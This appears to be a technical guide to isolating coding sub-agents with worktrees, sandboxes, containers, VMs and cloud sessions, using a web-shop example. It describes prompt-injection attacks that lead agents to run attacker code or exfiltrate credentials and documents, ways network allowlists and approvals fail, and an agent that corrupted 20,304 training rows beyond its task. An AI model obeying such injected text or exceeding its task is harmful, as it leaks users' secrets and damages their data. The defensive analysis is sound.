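| Who coordinates | The manager | The two agents, through messages |
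| What happens after a failed merge | An engineer fixes the conflict and tries again | Both agents fail, unless the small model can resolve it |

CooperBench also didn't test two agents in a shared workspace, so it can't show whether separate copies caused the failures. Its results still suggest that separate copies are a poor choice for two features that change the same code, at least without a manager and a chance to repair the merge. One agent should probably build both features.

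### Preventing overlap

A simpler approach is to make overlapping changes impossible to merge. *Glite ARF* (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for running many research experiments with coding agents. Each experiment has its own folder, branch and worktree. Before a merge, a script rejects any branch that has changed files outside its experiment's folder, apart from a short list of shared settings files.

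The researchers ran up to twelve sessions at once on a single Mac for a 273-task project, and no merge conflict reached the main branch. They use a script because agents still broke written rules in a few percent of cases, which added up over thousands of runs. In one incident, an agent that was supposed to add 2,244 rows of test data also recalculated existing data and corrupted 20,304 rows used for training.

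This is a record of one system in use rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show how twelve agents would have done in a shared workspace. Vesper, a system that searches for better algorithms, also gives each agent a worktree. But worktrees aren't among the factors listed for comparison in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), so Vesper's performance isn't evidence that worktrees help.

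The folder rule also suits experiments better than ordinary software. A rename has to change every file that uses the old name, so it can't stay in one folder. But the developer could apply the rule to other tasks, such as allowing the sub-agent that builds the invoice page to change only `invoices/`. This command lists every file a branch has changed since the merge base:

```bash
git diff --name-only main...invoice-page
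```

If the list includes `orders/api.py`, the developer can ask why before merging. The check doesn't show whether the changes are correct. In Philippov and colleagues' project, four datasets contained information about the answers the model was supposed to predict. The files were in the right places, but the results were implausibly good, and the researchers had to remove the data.

Developers who run several agents try to keep the agents' work separate. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agents, most often with three sessions at a time. Eleven of them divided the code or the tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. Many also used branches or worktrees, although one used a single branch because having several became too confusing. Two kept each agent in a separate project, and one accepted overlaps and resolved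 the conflicts later.

One participant found that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. The interviews are from a small group of experienced users at one company, but this finding agrees with the benchmark results for closely linked code. For the web shop, this means finishing and merging the rename before starting work on the invoice page. Work on the product search can run alongside either task, as long as the search doesn't use the price field.

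## Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines on one computer

The main worry with subtask (c), the trial of the currency package, is that the package could send a password to a stranger, because a worktree doesn't block access to the developer's keys or network. Testing the merged code can catch a broken invoice page, but it can't undo a leak. An operating-system sandbox, a container or a virtual machine can remove much of that access without moving the work to another computer.

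### Operating-system sandboxes

The harness applies a sandbox's limits on files and network addresses when it starts a command, and any program the command starts inherits them. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits in Codex therefore cover git, package managers and test runners as well as Codex's own file tools.

Claude Code's worktree checks miss a `sed -i` command that edits the main checkout, but a sandbox can block it. If the sandbox allows writing only in the worktree, the kernel refuses the edit, whichever program attempts it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also argues for operating-system limits, because a harness can inspect a command before it runs but can't see or control what the resulting programs do.

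On Linux, Codex isolates commands with a program called Bubblewrap, which gives each command its own view of the system. Barbaste and colleagues explain that Codex makes the whole disk read-only, restores write access to the directories the command may change, and blocks its network access. A kernel feature called seccomp also limits which requests the command can make to the kernel. On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt system, which enforces a list of allowed and forbidden actions.

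According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Every Windows process has a token that records whose permissions it uses. Codex starts commands with a restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the user and an identity that Codex created for the sandbox have permission to change the file. Codex gives that identity write access only to the working directory and any other folders the user has chosen.

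Blocking the network on Windows was harder. OpenAI's first version changed settings so that common tools tried to connect through a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. The current version runs commands as a separate Windows user, and the firewall blocks that user's network access. Setting this up requires administrator permission.

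### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox usually starts with the developer's own system and restricts access to parts of it. A container starts with a separate set of files, called an image, and can access only the host folders that the user mounts (makes available inside it). It also has its own processes and network ports, so two agents in separate containers can each run the shop on port 3000.

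Containers share the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own kernel on a hypervisor, the software that simulates the computer. gVisor, a compromise between the two, handles most of a container's kernel requests in a separate program, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

| Arrangement | What it adds to a separate directory | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Limits on the files and network each command can reach | A mistake in the rules exposes whatever they should have covered. A kernel flaw could expose the whole computer |
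| Container | Its own files, processes and network | A kernel flaw could expose the host and every other container |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel as well | A flaw in its kernel exposes only the virtual machine. Reaching the host normally takes a second flaw, in the hypervisor |

None of these barriers protects a folder that the user has mounted with write access. An agent in a virtual machine can still delete everything in that folder.

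The weakest part may also be something a company added around the barrier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that established components such as hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but a network filter Anthropic wrote itself let data out.

Stronger isolation generally takes longer to start. Anthropic describes its operating-system sandbox as low-latency, while a container has to start up and a virtual machine has to boot. Luis Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* describes virtual machines as heavier and slower to boot than containers. The difference may be small in practice. *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* reports that a virtual machine took seconds to start on a fast computer and wasn't obviously slower than Docker, a widely used container program. These are general descriptions and one developer's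 experience, not benchmarks. A few seconds hardly matter to a sub-agent that works for ten minutes, but they would matter if the harness started a new virtual machine for every command.

Other drawbacks can be more inconvenient. ptgamr points out in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review* that running an agent in a container becomes awkward when the project itself uses Docker to start its services. Anthropic also found that companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machines. It now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

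### One command through Codex

Barbaste and colleagues describe four layers of control in Codex: a written policy, hooks, a reviewing model and the sandbox. Suppose the user has turned on automatic review, and a sub-agent in subtask (c) runs `pip install` for the currency package.

1. Codex compares the command with its written policy, which can allow a command, forbid it or require approval. In this example, no rule matches.
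2. If the user has set up a hook for this kind of command, Codex runs it. The hook can block the command.
3. Codex starts the command in the sandbox. The installation fails because the network is off by default.
4. Codex looks at the exit code and error message to work out whether the sandbox caused the failure. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026) shows that it then asks for approval to try again with wider limits.
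5. The request goes to the reviewing model, Guardian, instead of the user. Besides the action itself, Guardian sees a shortened transcript, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.
6. If Guardian approves, Codex runs the command again. Otherwise, it gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround.

A policy rule might look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
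    decision = "forbidden",
    match = [["git", "push", "origin", "main"]],
    not_match = [["git", "status"]],
)
```

The last two settings are tests that Codex checks when it loads the rule, so a user finds out early if the rule matches the wrong commands. Rules that allow commands need more care, because a matching command can run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns against allowing every command that starts with `python` or `curl`, since either program can do almost anything.

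After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but Guardian reviews it again and can still refuse.

Guardian reviews only actions that need approval, such as those that would cross the sandbox's boundary. If a sub-agent deletes every file in its own working directory, Guardian doesn't review the command because it stays inside the boundary. Guardian can also approve a command without checking everything it will do. An approved `pip install` may download a stranger's code and run it with network access, and Codex's default settings let commands read files almost anywhere on the disk.

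### Prompt injection and stolen secrets

The package can be dangerous even without malicious code. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that causes a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through something it reads while working, such as a web page, a repository or the output of a tool. The model receives this material as text, along with the user's request, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish information from instructions.

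Suppose the currency package's README contains an extra setup step:

1. The sub-agent reads the README to learn how to install the package.
2. The README says that the package must "validate the environment" and gives a command for doing so.
3. The sub-agent runs the command, which reads the database password from `.env` and sends it to the attacker's server.
4. The sub-agent reports that setup succeeded.

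The command changes no files, so limits on writing wouldn't stop it. It needs to read the password and reach the attacker's server, so blocking either one would prevent the theft. Codex's defaults block the network but usually leave the password readable. If a user turns on network access, the password is no longer protected.

A list of safe commands can fail to stop this kind of attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a prompt injection that researchers hid at the bottom of a GitHub README. It led an agent from the data company Snowflake to download and run an attacker's code. The harness listed `cat`, which displays files, as safe, but didn't check whether a `cat` command contained other commands. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

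Human approval has limits too. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes, but Anthropic says people pay less attention as the prompts add up. In an internal security exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine instructions but contained a request for the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks for departures from the user's wishes had little to detect, because the instructions came from the user.

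Models have become much better at resisting indirect attacks. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, a single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. In some runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

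Limiting the network to approved domains helps, but an approved domain may offer services the user didn't have in mind. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could contact Anthropic's API because it needed the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that API to an attacker's account, using the attacker's key. Anthropic's filter now accepts only requests that use the session's own token. Similarly, if the web shop's developer allows GitHub so that the sub-agent can download a package, the sub-agent might also be able to upload the shop's code there.

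The settings can also be confusing. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex enforces a user's list of allowed domains only if the `network_proxy` feature is on. If a user turns on network access but leaves that feature off, commands get an unrestricted connection.

Another defense is to keep the real credentials out of the sandbox. Commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved server. An attacker who steals the placeholder gains nothing, but a misled agent can still use the real key through the proxy, so the key should have as few permissions as possible.

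### What NVIDIA's red team requires

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more:

| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known, trusted destinations | Mandatory | Stops stolen data from leaving and attackers from taking remote control |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Protects files that run automatically, such as shell startup scripts |
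| Block changes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Stops an attacker from adding hooks or tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides keys and private files |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks, tool servers and scripts as well as commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Reduces the damage from a kernel flaw |
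| Require approval for each exception | Recommended | Stops one approval from covering later, different actions |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | Makes them harder to steal |
| Clean up or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from building up |

The rule on configuration files applies even inside the workspace, and NVIDIA says a user's approval shouldn't override it. Past flaws in Claude Code illustrate the danger. In one, a repository could include a settings file with a hook, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

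Codex makes `.git` and its own configuration folders read-only, even inside a directory where commands can write. In a worktree, this protection extends to the main repository's `.git` directory. It should stop the currency package in the earlier example from planting a git filter that runs later, but an ordinary commit will probably need approval too.

NVIDIA's advice on exceptions is stricter than OpenAI's internal practice. NVIDIA says that approving an action once and then letting it run repeatedly isn't an adequate control, whereas OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users can approve a type of action for the whole session. Asking every time gives users more chances to catch an attack, but they may stop reading the prompts if there are too many. To keep exceptions rare, NVIDIA recommends allowing routine work inside the workspace automatically.

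### Should a harness have its own sandbox?

Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Codex and Gemini CLI have the most extensive built-in sandboxes, which support Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code has one for Linux and macOS, but users have to turn it on.

A built-in sandbox lets an agent use the developer's actual files and tools with little setup. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but rejected it partly because Codex needed to work directly in the user's environment. A sandbox can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about most actions inside its limits.

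Hermes instead lets users choose whether commands run on the local computer, in a Docker or Singularity container, on another machine over SSH, or on one of two hosted services. Local commands run without an operating-system sandbox, but Hermes blocks 12 especially destructive types of command and checks for 47 other dangerous patterns. In a container, it skips the check for dangerous patterns unless the user has mounted a folder from the host. Skipping the check is reasonable for commands that can only damage a disposable container, but the container may still have credentials or a network connection.

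Pi, a coding agent with a deliberately small core, has no built-in sandbox. According to its documentation, as quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A user who believes a weak sandbox is secure may run code they would otherwise refuse. Pi's current documentation recommends relying on the operating system or virtualization instead, and describes running the whole agent in a container, virtual machine or sandbox as usually the strongest practical option.

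OpenAI's first attempt at blocking the network on Windows supports Pi's concern, since it stopped ordinary tools but not a hostile program. OpenCode's source code even uses the word "sandbox" for worktrees, which don't restrict what a program can reach. But Pi's argument is much weaker against sandboxes that the operating system enforces, as Codex's now are. Pi's approach is reasonable for experts who will set up their own container, but it leaves everyone else with no protection, so a sandbox that is on by default will protect many more people.

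Running a sandbox inside a container can be difficult. Codex's Linux sandbox, for example, may not work if the container blocks kernel features that the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI tells users to turn off the sandbox and rely on the container. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### Keeping the agent outside

A container that holds a whole agent must also hold whatever the agent needs, such as a way to contact its model. The alternative is to leave the agent on the host and isolate only its commands. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this an external sandbox. In November he and the research lab Prime Radiant released three prototypes, which work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

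When the agent issues a command, the harness sends it to a small server on the same computer, which runs it inside a Linux system. The command can access only the folders the user has mounted, and it has no network access unless the user allows particular hosts. A proxy can add API keys to requests without exposing them to the agent. Willison argues that this design makes the boundary easier to inspect and stops the agent from changing its own program. The design also doesn't depend on a model's judgment, which is useful for people who want to try cheaper models that are easier to mislead.

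One of the prototypes emulates a computer with software called v86, another uses Apple's container system, and a third uses a virtual machine. The v86 version is easy to try because it needs only Node.js, but emulation may make it slow to start. An earlier browser tool that Willison built with v86 typically took 10 to 30 seconds to boot.

Anthropic moved Claude Cowork in the same direction. The agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, so it couldn't run if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and kept its code execution inside, which lets the agent help the user fix such problems. Anthropic says this had little effect on security. However, one advantage of the original design was that no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to make exceptions for the agent.

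An external sandbox protects the host only from actions that run inside the sandbox. Pi can run its built-in tools in a small virtual machine called Gondolin, but its other extensions still run on the host unless their developers have adapted them. According to Pi's guide to isolated environments, commands in Gondolin also receive the host's environment variables, so they can read any API key stored there.

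### The currency package in a container

For subtask (c), the sub-agent needs a private copy of the code, a private database, and a way to install the package without exposing anything valuable. A clone of the repository works better than a worktree because a worktree would also need the main repository mounted in the container. A clone has its own history and settings and, like a worktree, leaves out ignored files such as `.env`.

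The developer could prepare the trial like this, replacing `PACKAGE_NAME` with the real name:

```bash
# 1. Make a separate copy of the repository
git clone --no-hardlinks /home/dev/shop /home/dev/shop-currency

# 2. Install the package away from the shop's code
mkdir /home/dev/currency-pkg
docker run --rm --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" \
    -v /home/dev/currency-pkg:/pkg \
    python:3.13-slim pip install --target /pkg PACKAGE_NAME

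# 3. Start a new database with no internet connection
docker network create --internal trial-net
docker run -d --name trial-db --network trial-net \
    -e POSTGRES_DB=shop -e POSTGRES_PASSWORD=trial postgres:17

# 4. Start a container for the sub-agent's commands
docker run -d --name trial --network trial-net \
    --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" -w /workspace \
    -v /home/dev/shop-currency:/workspace \
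    -v /home/dev/currency-pkg:/pkg:ro -e PYTHONPATH=/pkg \
    -e DATABASE_URL=postgresql://postgres:trial@trial-db/shop \
    shop-dev sleep infinity
```

`shop-dev` stands for an image that contains Python 3.13 and the shop's usual packages. The installer in step 2 can use the internet, but there are no secrets or shop files for it to steal. In step 4, the package can read the shop's code but has no internet connection. The harness sends each of the sub-agent's commands to the step 4 container. The sub-agent shouldn't control Docker, because it could then start another container with the developer's whole disk mounted.

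The new database starts empty, so the sub-agent first runs the shop's existing migrations and adds some made-up orders. Then it runs the new migration. If that fails halfway, the developer can delete the database with `docker rm -f -v trial-db` and start again. The shop's normal development database stays unchanged. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that two containers can still interfere if they use the same database or host folder, so a second trial would need its own database and folder.

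Without internet access, part of the package may not work. A currency converter, for example, probably downloads exchange rates. The sub-agent can test it with a saved set of rates, or the developer can add a proxy that allows connections only to the rate provider. Docker's internal network may leave some services on the developer's computer reachable, so those services still need passwords.

The developer has to be careful when bringing the work back. The package could have changed files in the clone, including its git hooks, which would run outside the container if the developer used git there. If the sub-agent has committed its work to a branch called `currency-trial`, it is safer to fetch that branch from the main checkout:

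```bash
cd /home/dev/shop
git fetch /home/dev/shop-currency currency-trial
git diff main...FETCH_HEAD
```

Fetching copies the commits but not the clone's hooks or settings. The developer can then read the changes before merging them.

This setup suits an unfamiliar package that is probably not malicious. If the developer thinks the package may be malicious, a disposable virtual machine is safer, because a container still depends on the host's kernel. A successful trial in a virtual machine still doesn't prove that the package is safe, because malicious code could stay inactive until the developer installs it in the live shop, where it would have access to real customer data and the internet.

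## Running sub-agents on other machines

A container or virtual machine on the developer's laptop stops when the laptop shuts down, and running several can use up its memory. A remote session, in which the agent's commands run on a different computer, avoids both problems. It also further isolates the developer's disk from the currency package. But the two computers no longer share files, and the connection between them can drop mid-task.

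### A cloud session, step by step

Suppose the web-shop developer sends subtask (c), the trial of the currency package and its database migration, to Claude Code's cloud service. According to Anthropic, the session runs like this:

1. The developer types `claude --cloud` followed by the task. Anthropic allocates a new virtual machine with roughly 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space.
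2. The machine clones the shop's repository from GitHub.
3. If the developer has written a setup script, it runs now and installs the shop's packages.
4. The service applies the developer's network rules. By default, the session can reach package registries and a long list of other approved sites.
5. Claude edits the code and runs the tests. The developer can watch, send instructions or close the laptop.
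6. Claude pushes a branch to GitHub. The developer reviews the changes and can then open a pull request or ask for more work in the same session.

Nobody approves individual shell commands along the way, because cloud sessions don't offer manual mode. The developer chooses between auto, accept-edits and plan mode.

Anthropic's default network rules allow connections to `storage.googleapis.com` and every address under `amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage there, so a malicious package could probably send stolen code to an attacker's account. Other lists of approved domains have the same weakness. The developer can replace the default list with a shorter one.

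OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex cloud first runs a setup script with internet access and any secrets the user has stored. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent starts. When the agent finishes, the user receives an answer and a list of changes, and can open a pull request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that turning internet access back on exposes the agent to prompt injection and could let code or secrets leak.

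Both services save the disk after setup so that later sessions start faster. Claude Code keeps this copy for about seven days and Codex for up to 12 hours. If the currency package were malicious, any files it planted during setup could reappear in later sessions. In Codex, it could also read the secrets during setup and send them out. An unfamiliar package therefore doesn't belong in the usual setup script. In Claude Code, the developer can ask the agent to install the package during the session instead, since those installations don't carry over. In Codex, the agent is normally offline during the session, so a separate environment with no secrets would be safer.

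### What stays behind

The cloud machine copies the repository from GitHub, not from the laptop, so much of the developer's setup doesn't travel:

| On the laptop | In a Claude Code cloud session |
|---|---|
| The uncommitted discount page | Missing |
| Commits the developer hasn't pushed | Missing |
| Passwords in an ignored `.env` file | Missing, unless the developer enters them in the cloud settings |
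| The development database | Missing. PostgreSQL comes with the machine, but Claude has to start it and create the tables |
| Personal settings and hooks | Missing, unless a setup script recreates them |
| Logins to other services | Missing |

Most of these gaps help the currency trial, but they can lead to incomplete work in the rename. If the current branch isn't on GitHub, Anthropic says the session still starts, but from an older pushed commit or the default branch. Claude Code prints a warning, which a script could easily ignore.

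Sometimes Claude Code uploads the local repository instead, for example when the repository has no remote server. The upload normally includes the history of every branch and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, but not on Windows, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys. On any system, the uploaded history could include a password that someone committed and later deleted.

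Protections may also be missing on the other machine. As described earlier, a developer can use a hook to block SQL commands that change data. A cloud session with one repository loads the hooks committed there, but a session with several repositories doesn't load hooks from any of them.

### Hosted and self-run machines

Some products provide a complete agent, while others provide only a machine for one:

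| System | Machine | Who runs it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Virtual machine | Anthropic | An agent that pushes a branch |
| Codex cloud | Container | OpenAI | An agent that returns an answer and a list of changes |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Container | Cloudflare | A machine controlled by the developer's own program |
| Docker Cloud Sandboxes | MicroVM (a small virtual machine) | Docker | A machine for running a coding agent |
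| Denicola's setup | Virtual machine | The user, on a home desktop | Full control, and all the maintenance |

A program using Cloudflare requests a sandbox by name, and Cloudflare wakes the sandbox if it is asleep or starts it if it doesn't exist yet. The program can then clone a repository, run commands and read their output. The developer still has to supply the agent and decide what it may do.

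Docker promotes its sandboxes as using the same commands on a laptop and in the cloud, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). A developer could try the currency package locally and later move similar jobs to Docker's machines without learning new tools.

Organisations can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own computers, a feature that Anthropic (2026) released as a public beta in August. This keeps the code on the organisation's machines, but the organisation is responsible for isolation and for supplying git credentials.

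*My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026* (Denicola, 2026) describes a cheaper option. Denicola runs Claude Code and Codex in a disposable Linux virtual machine on an always-on desktop, and connects from his laptop or phone over Tailscale, a private network. He wanted work to continue after he closed his laptop, and to switch computers without losing uncommitted or ignored files. All the work stays on one machine, so he doesn't need to copy those files.

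Denicola turned off Codex's approval requests and sandbox so that he could leave several agents working. The virtual machine is then the main barrier, and his network settings can weaken it. He allows remote logins to all his computers without frequent re-checks, so a misled agent could probably reach his laptop too. He notes that people can allow logins only on the virtual machine if their agents don't need files from elsewhere. That setting is better for anyone testing untrusted code.

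### Who starts the remote agent

A user can send a task to another machine with `claude --cloud` and receive the result. OpenAI's *Codex web* describes the same arrangement, with tasks running in the background and in parallel. Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Task Application* (2026) shows that users can also submit Codex tasks from a terminal with `codex cloud exec`. These remote sessions are not sub-agents, because no parent agent delegates the work or reads the result.

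| Arrangement | Who starts the agent | Who receives its result |
|---|---|---|
| `claude --cloud` or a Codex cloud task | The user | The user |
| A sub-agent inside a Claude Code cloud session | The session's main agent | The main agent, on the same virtual machine |
| Projects in Claude Code or Cursor | A coordinating agent | The coordinating agent, which reports to the user |

Claude Code's sub-agents (second row) work the same way in the cloud as they do locally. They run on a different machine from the user but on the same machine as their parent, so two of them can still overwrite each other's edits.

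Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor let a parent agent start agents on other machines. In Claude Code's Projects feature, the user gives Claude related tasks in one conversation, and Claude runs them as parallel cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*. The sessions share repositories, instructions and memory. But they don't run hooks from a repository's settings file, so a developer who relies on such a hook to block dangerous commands needs another safeguard.

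In Cursor's feature, also called Projects, a coordinator agent runs on its own cloud computer and directs other agents but doesn't write code itself. When something needs testing on the user's machine, the coordinator can start an agent there. This would help with an app that needs a phone plugged into the laptop, for example. But that machine holds the user's files and logins, so testing there loses part of the benefit of running agents elsewhere.

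Claude Code has no documented setting that lets an ordinary local parent run a sub-agent on another machine. The parent could run `claude --cloud` in its shell if its permissions allow, but that command starts an independent session and doesn't return the finished work, so the parent would have to watch GitHub for the new branch.

### Adding credentials outside the machine

A remote agent that needs a password or key for a service can use the kind of proxy described earlier, which runs outside the agent's machine and adds it to approved requests. This is called credential injection.

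Suppose the currency package downloads exchange rates from a paid service. In Claude Code's cloud settings, the developer saves the key as a "network secret" and lists the host that may receive it. The agent then sends a request without a key, and the proxy completes it:

```
Leaving the virtual machine:
    GET /latest
    Host: api.rates.example

Arriving at the rate service:
    GET /latest
    Host: api.rates.example
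    Authorization: Bearer REAL_KEY
```

The key never appears in the machine's files or environment variables. Cloudflare uses the same method but lets developers write the proxy's rules. For example, a rule could add the key only to requests that read data.

A misled agent can still misuse the key through the proxy, so the shop should use a key that can only read exchange rates. Saving a secret in Claude Code also lets sessions reach the secret's host, even if the network rules would otherwise block it.

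Claude Code's proxy for GitHub is stricter. It replaces the limited credential used inside the virtual machine with the real one outside it, and accepts GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It also blocks branch deletion, but it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so the developer should protect `main` in GitHub's settings. A GitHub token set as an environment variable enters the machine unchanged, and any command there can read it.

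Codex cloud removes secrets before the agent starts, which is simpler and also prevents their misuse during the agent phase. However, the agent can't use those secrets to call a private service while it works. For developers building their own agents, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, which is another name for this kind of proxy.

### When contact is lost

Suppose the shop has overcharged a customer, and a parent agent asks a remote sub-agent to refund $25. The connection drops and no answer arrives. The parent can't tell which of these things happened:

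| What happened | What the parent sees | Result of sending the request again |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No answer | One refund |
| The sub-agent is still working on it | No answer | Possibly two refunds |
| The sub-agent made the refund, but its answer was lost | No answer | Two refunds |

Waiting longer may settle the second case, but it can't distinguish the first from the third. A local sub-agent can also fail without reporting back, but the parent can usually check its process and files directly. If the sub-agent is remote, the fault that blocked its reply may also prevent the parent from checking.

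Some systems make disconnections less damaging. Cloudflare stores a terminal's output on its servers and replays what the user missed. Claude Code's Remote Control lets people steer a session on their own computer from another device. Anthropic says it reconnects by itself after the computer sleeps or loses its network. Denicola found that the ChatGPT desktop app handled disconnections gracefully, but remote sessions he had started from the Claude desktop app failed when he closed the app.

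Remote machines may also disappear while nobody is using them. A Claude Code virtual machine pauses after a few minutes without activity, and Anthropic can later reclaim it. Waiting for approval to use some outside tools counts as inactivity, so a session can expire before the user answers. When the user reopens it, the conversation returns on a new machine, but shell commands and sub-agents that were still running do not. Claude Code notifies the agent of the ones that stopped. If one of them was migrating a database elsewhere, the agent should check how far the migration got before running it again.

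### Making a retry harmless

A retry is safe if the service can recognise that it has already done the work. The usual method is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The shop's refund function could use one like this:

```python
def refund(key, order_id, amount):
    with db.transaction():
        if not db.claim_key(key):        # another request already used it
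            return db.saved_result(key)
        result = credit_account(order_id, amount)
        db.save_result(key, result)
        return result
```

The parent sends the key `refund-1042-overcharge`. The first request credits $25 to the customer's shop account and saves the result under that key, but the answer gets lost. Each time the parent retries, `claim_key` finds the key in the database and the function returns the saved result without crediting the customer again.

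Several details have to be right:

- The harness must choose the key before the first attempt and save it. If a model invents a new key for each retry, the service will treat each one as a new refund.
- A replacement sub-agent needs the same key as the sub-agent it replaces.
- The key should identify one decision. If it were just `refund-1042`, the shop couldn't give the customer a second refund for a different problem with the same order.
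- The database must save the key and the credit together. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a credit with no record of its key.
- If an outside company handles the payment, the shop's database can't undo a payment that company has made. The shop has to pass the key on, and the company has to check it too.

The problem is subtler with deployments. Repeating the request "make commit `4f1c2ab` live" changes nothing if that version is still in place, but if a developer has released a newer version since the first request, the retry will put the old one back. If the request has an identifier such as `deploy-unit-price-1`, the deployment service can detect that it has already carried it out and ignore the repeat.

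Retrying a launch can also create a duplicate remote agent. Each `claude --cloud` command creates a separate session, so repeating it after a lost reply may leave two agents working on the same package. Cloudflare's named sandboxes avoid this because a second request for `currency-trial` returns the same sandbox. However, the name identifies only the machine, so if the program sends the migration command twice, the sandbox will run it twice.

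Claude Code leaves some duplicate detection to the model. Its auto-fix feature watches a pull request and sends Claude each review comment or failed test. If an event is a duplicate, Claude is supposed to recognize that and do nothing. A stored key would catch duplicates more reliably. Anthropic warns that some repositories use comments to start deployments, so an unnecessary reply from Claude could trigger one.

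### Stopping a remote agent

A local harness can end a sub-agent's process directly, but a remote agent has to receive the instruction to stop. Closing the browser tab doesn't stop a Claude Code cloud session, which continues until it finishes the current task. The terminal command for sending a follow-up message queues it and exits without waiting for a reply, so a successful send doesn't mean that the agent has read an instruction to stop or acted on it.

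Withdrawing the agent's access is often more reliable because it doesn't require the agent's cooperation. In Claude Code, a change to the network rules reaches running sessions within about a minute, but it doesn't affect GitHub traffic or requests that use network secrets, so the user may need to cut those off separately. Archiving the cloud environment doesn't stop running sessions, which keep their secrets.

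Developers who build their own systems can have the remote machine stop a task if it hasn't heard from the parent for, say, five minutes. This works even when a stop command can't get through, but a short network failure might interrupt useful work. Claude Code sets time limits on individual commands. By default, a command that takes longer than 2 minutes moves to the background, where it can run for up to 30 more minutes.

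### Copies that drift apart

Unlike a worktree, a remote clone shares no new commits with the main checkout until one side pushes and the other fetches. If the developer merges the rename an hour after a cloud session starts, the session will keep writing `price` until someone tells it to update. Auto-fix doesn't solve this, because GitHub sends no notification when a change to the main branch creates a conflict with a pull request.

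Conversations can diverge too. Claude Code's `--teleport` command copies a cloud session to the developer's terminal, but new work there doesn't appear in the original. If the developer continues in the terminal and later sends the cloud session an instruction from a phone, two agents with the same early history may make different changes. The copy can also be incomplete, because it includes only the summary of any messages Claude Code has already summarised.

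Cursor synchronises a set of project files across its cloud and local agents, so they don't all have to rediscover the same background. This makes outdated context less likely, but a mistake in a shared file will reach every agent.

### Messages and protocols between machines

Claude Code's cross-session messaging lets one session send another a message about what has changed. When the feature launched in August 2026, sessions on different machines could only reply to each other, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026). Anthropic has since allowed them to start conversations. A message contains text that Claude has written, not files or the sender's conversation, so a session that receives "I've merged the rename" still has to fetch the new code.

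Delivery depends on the state of both sessions:

| Situation | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| The receiving machine is offline | It arrives after that machine reconnects |
| The receiver is a cloud session | It arrives, but the session can't send a message back to another machine |
| The sender isn't connected to Remote Control | It arrives without a return address |
| By default, the receiver skips permission prompts and the sender doesn't | Claude Code holds it for the user's approval and usually drops it after five minutes |
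| The receiver refuses messages | Claude Code doesn't send it |

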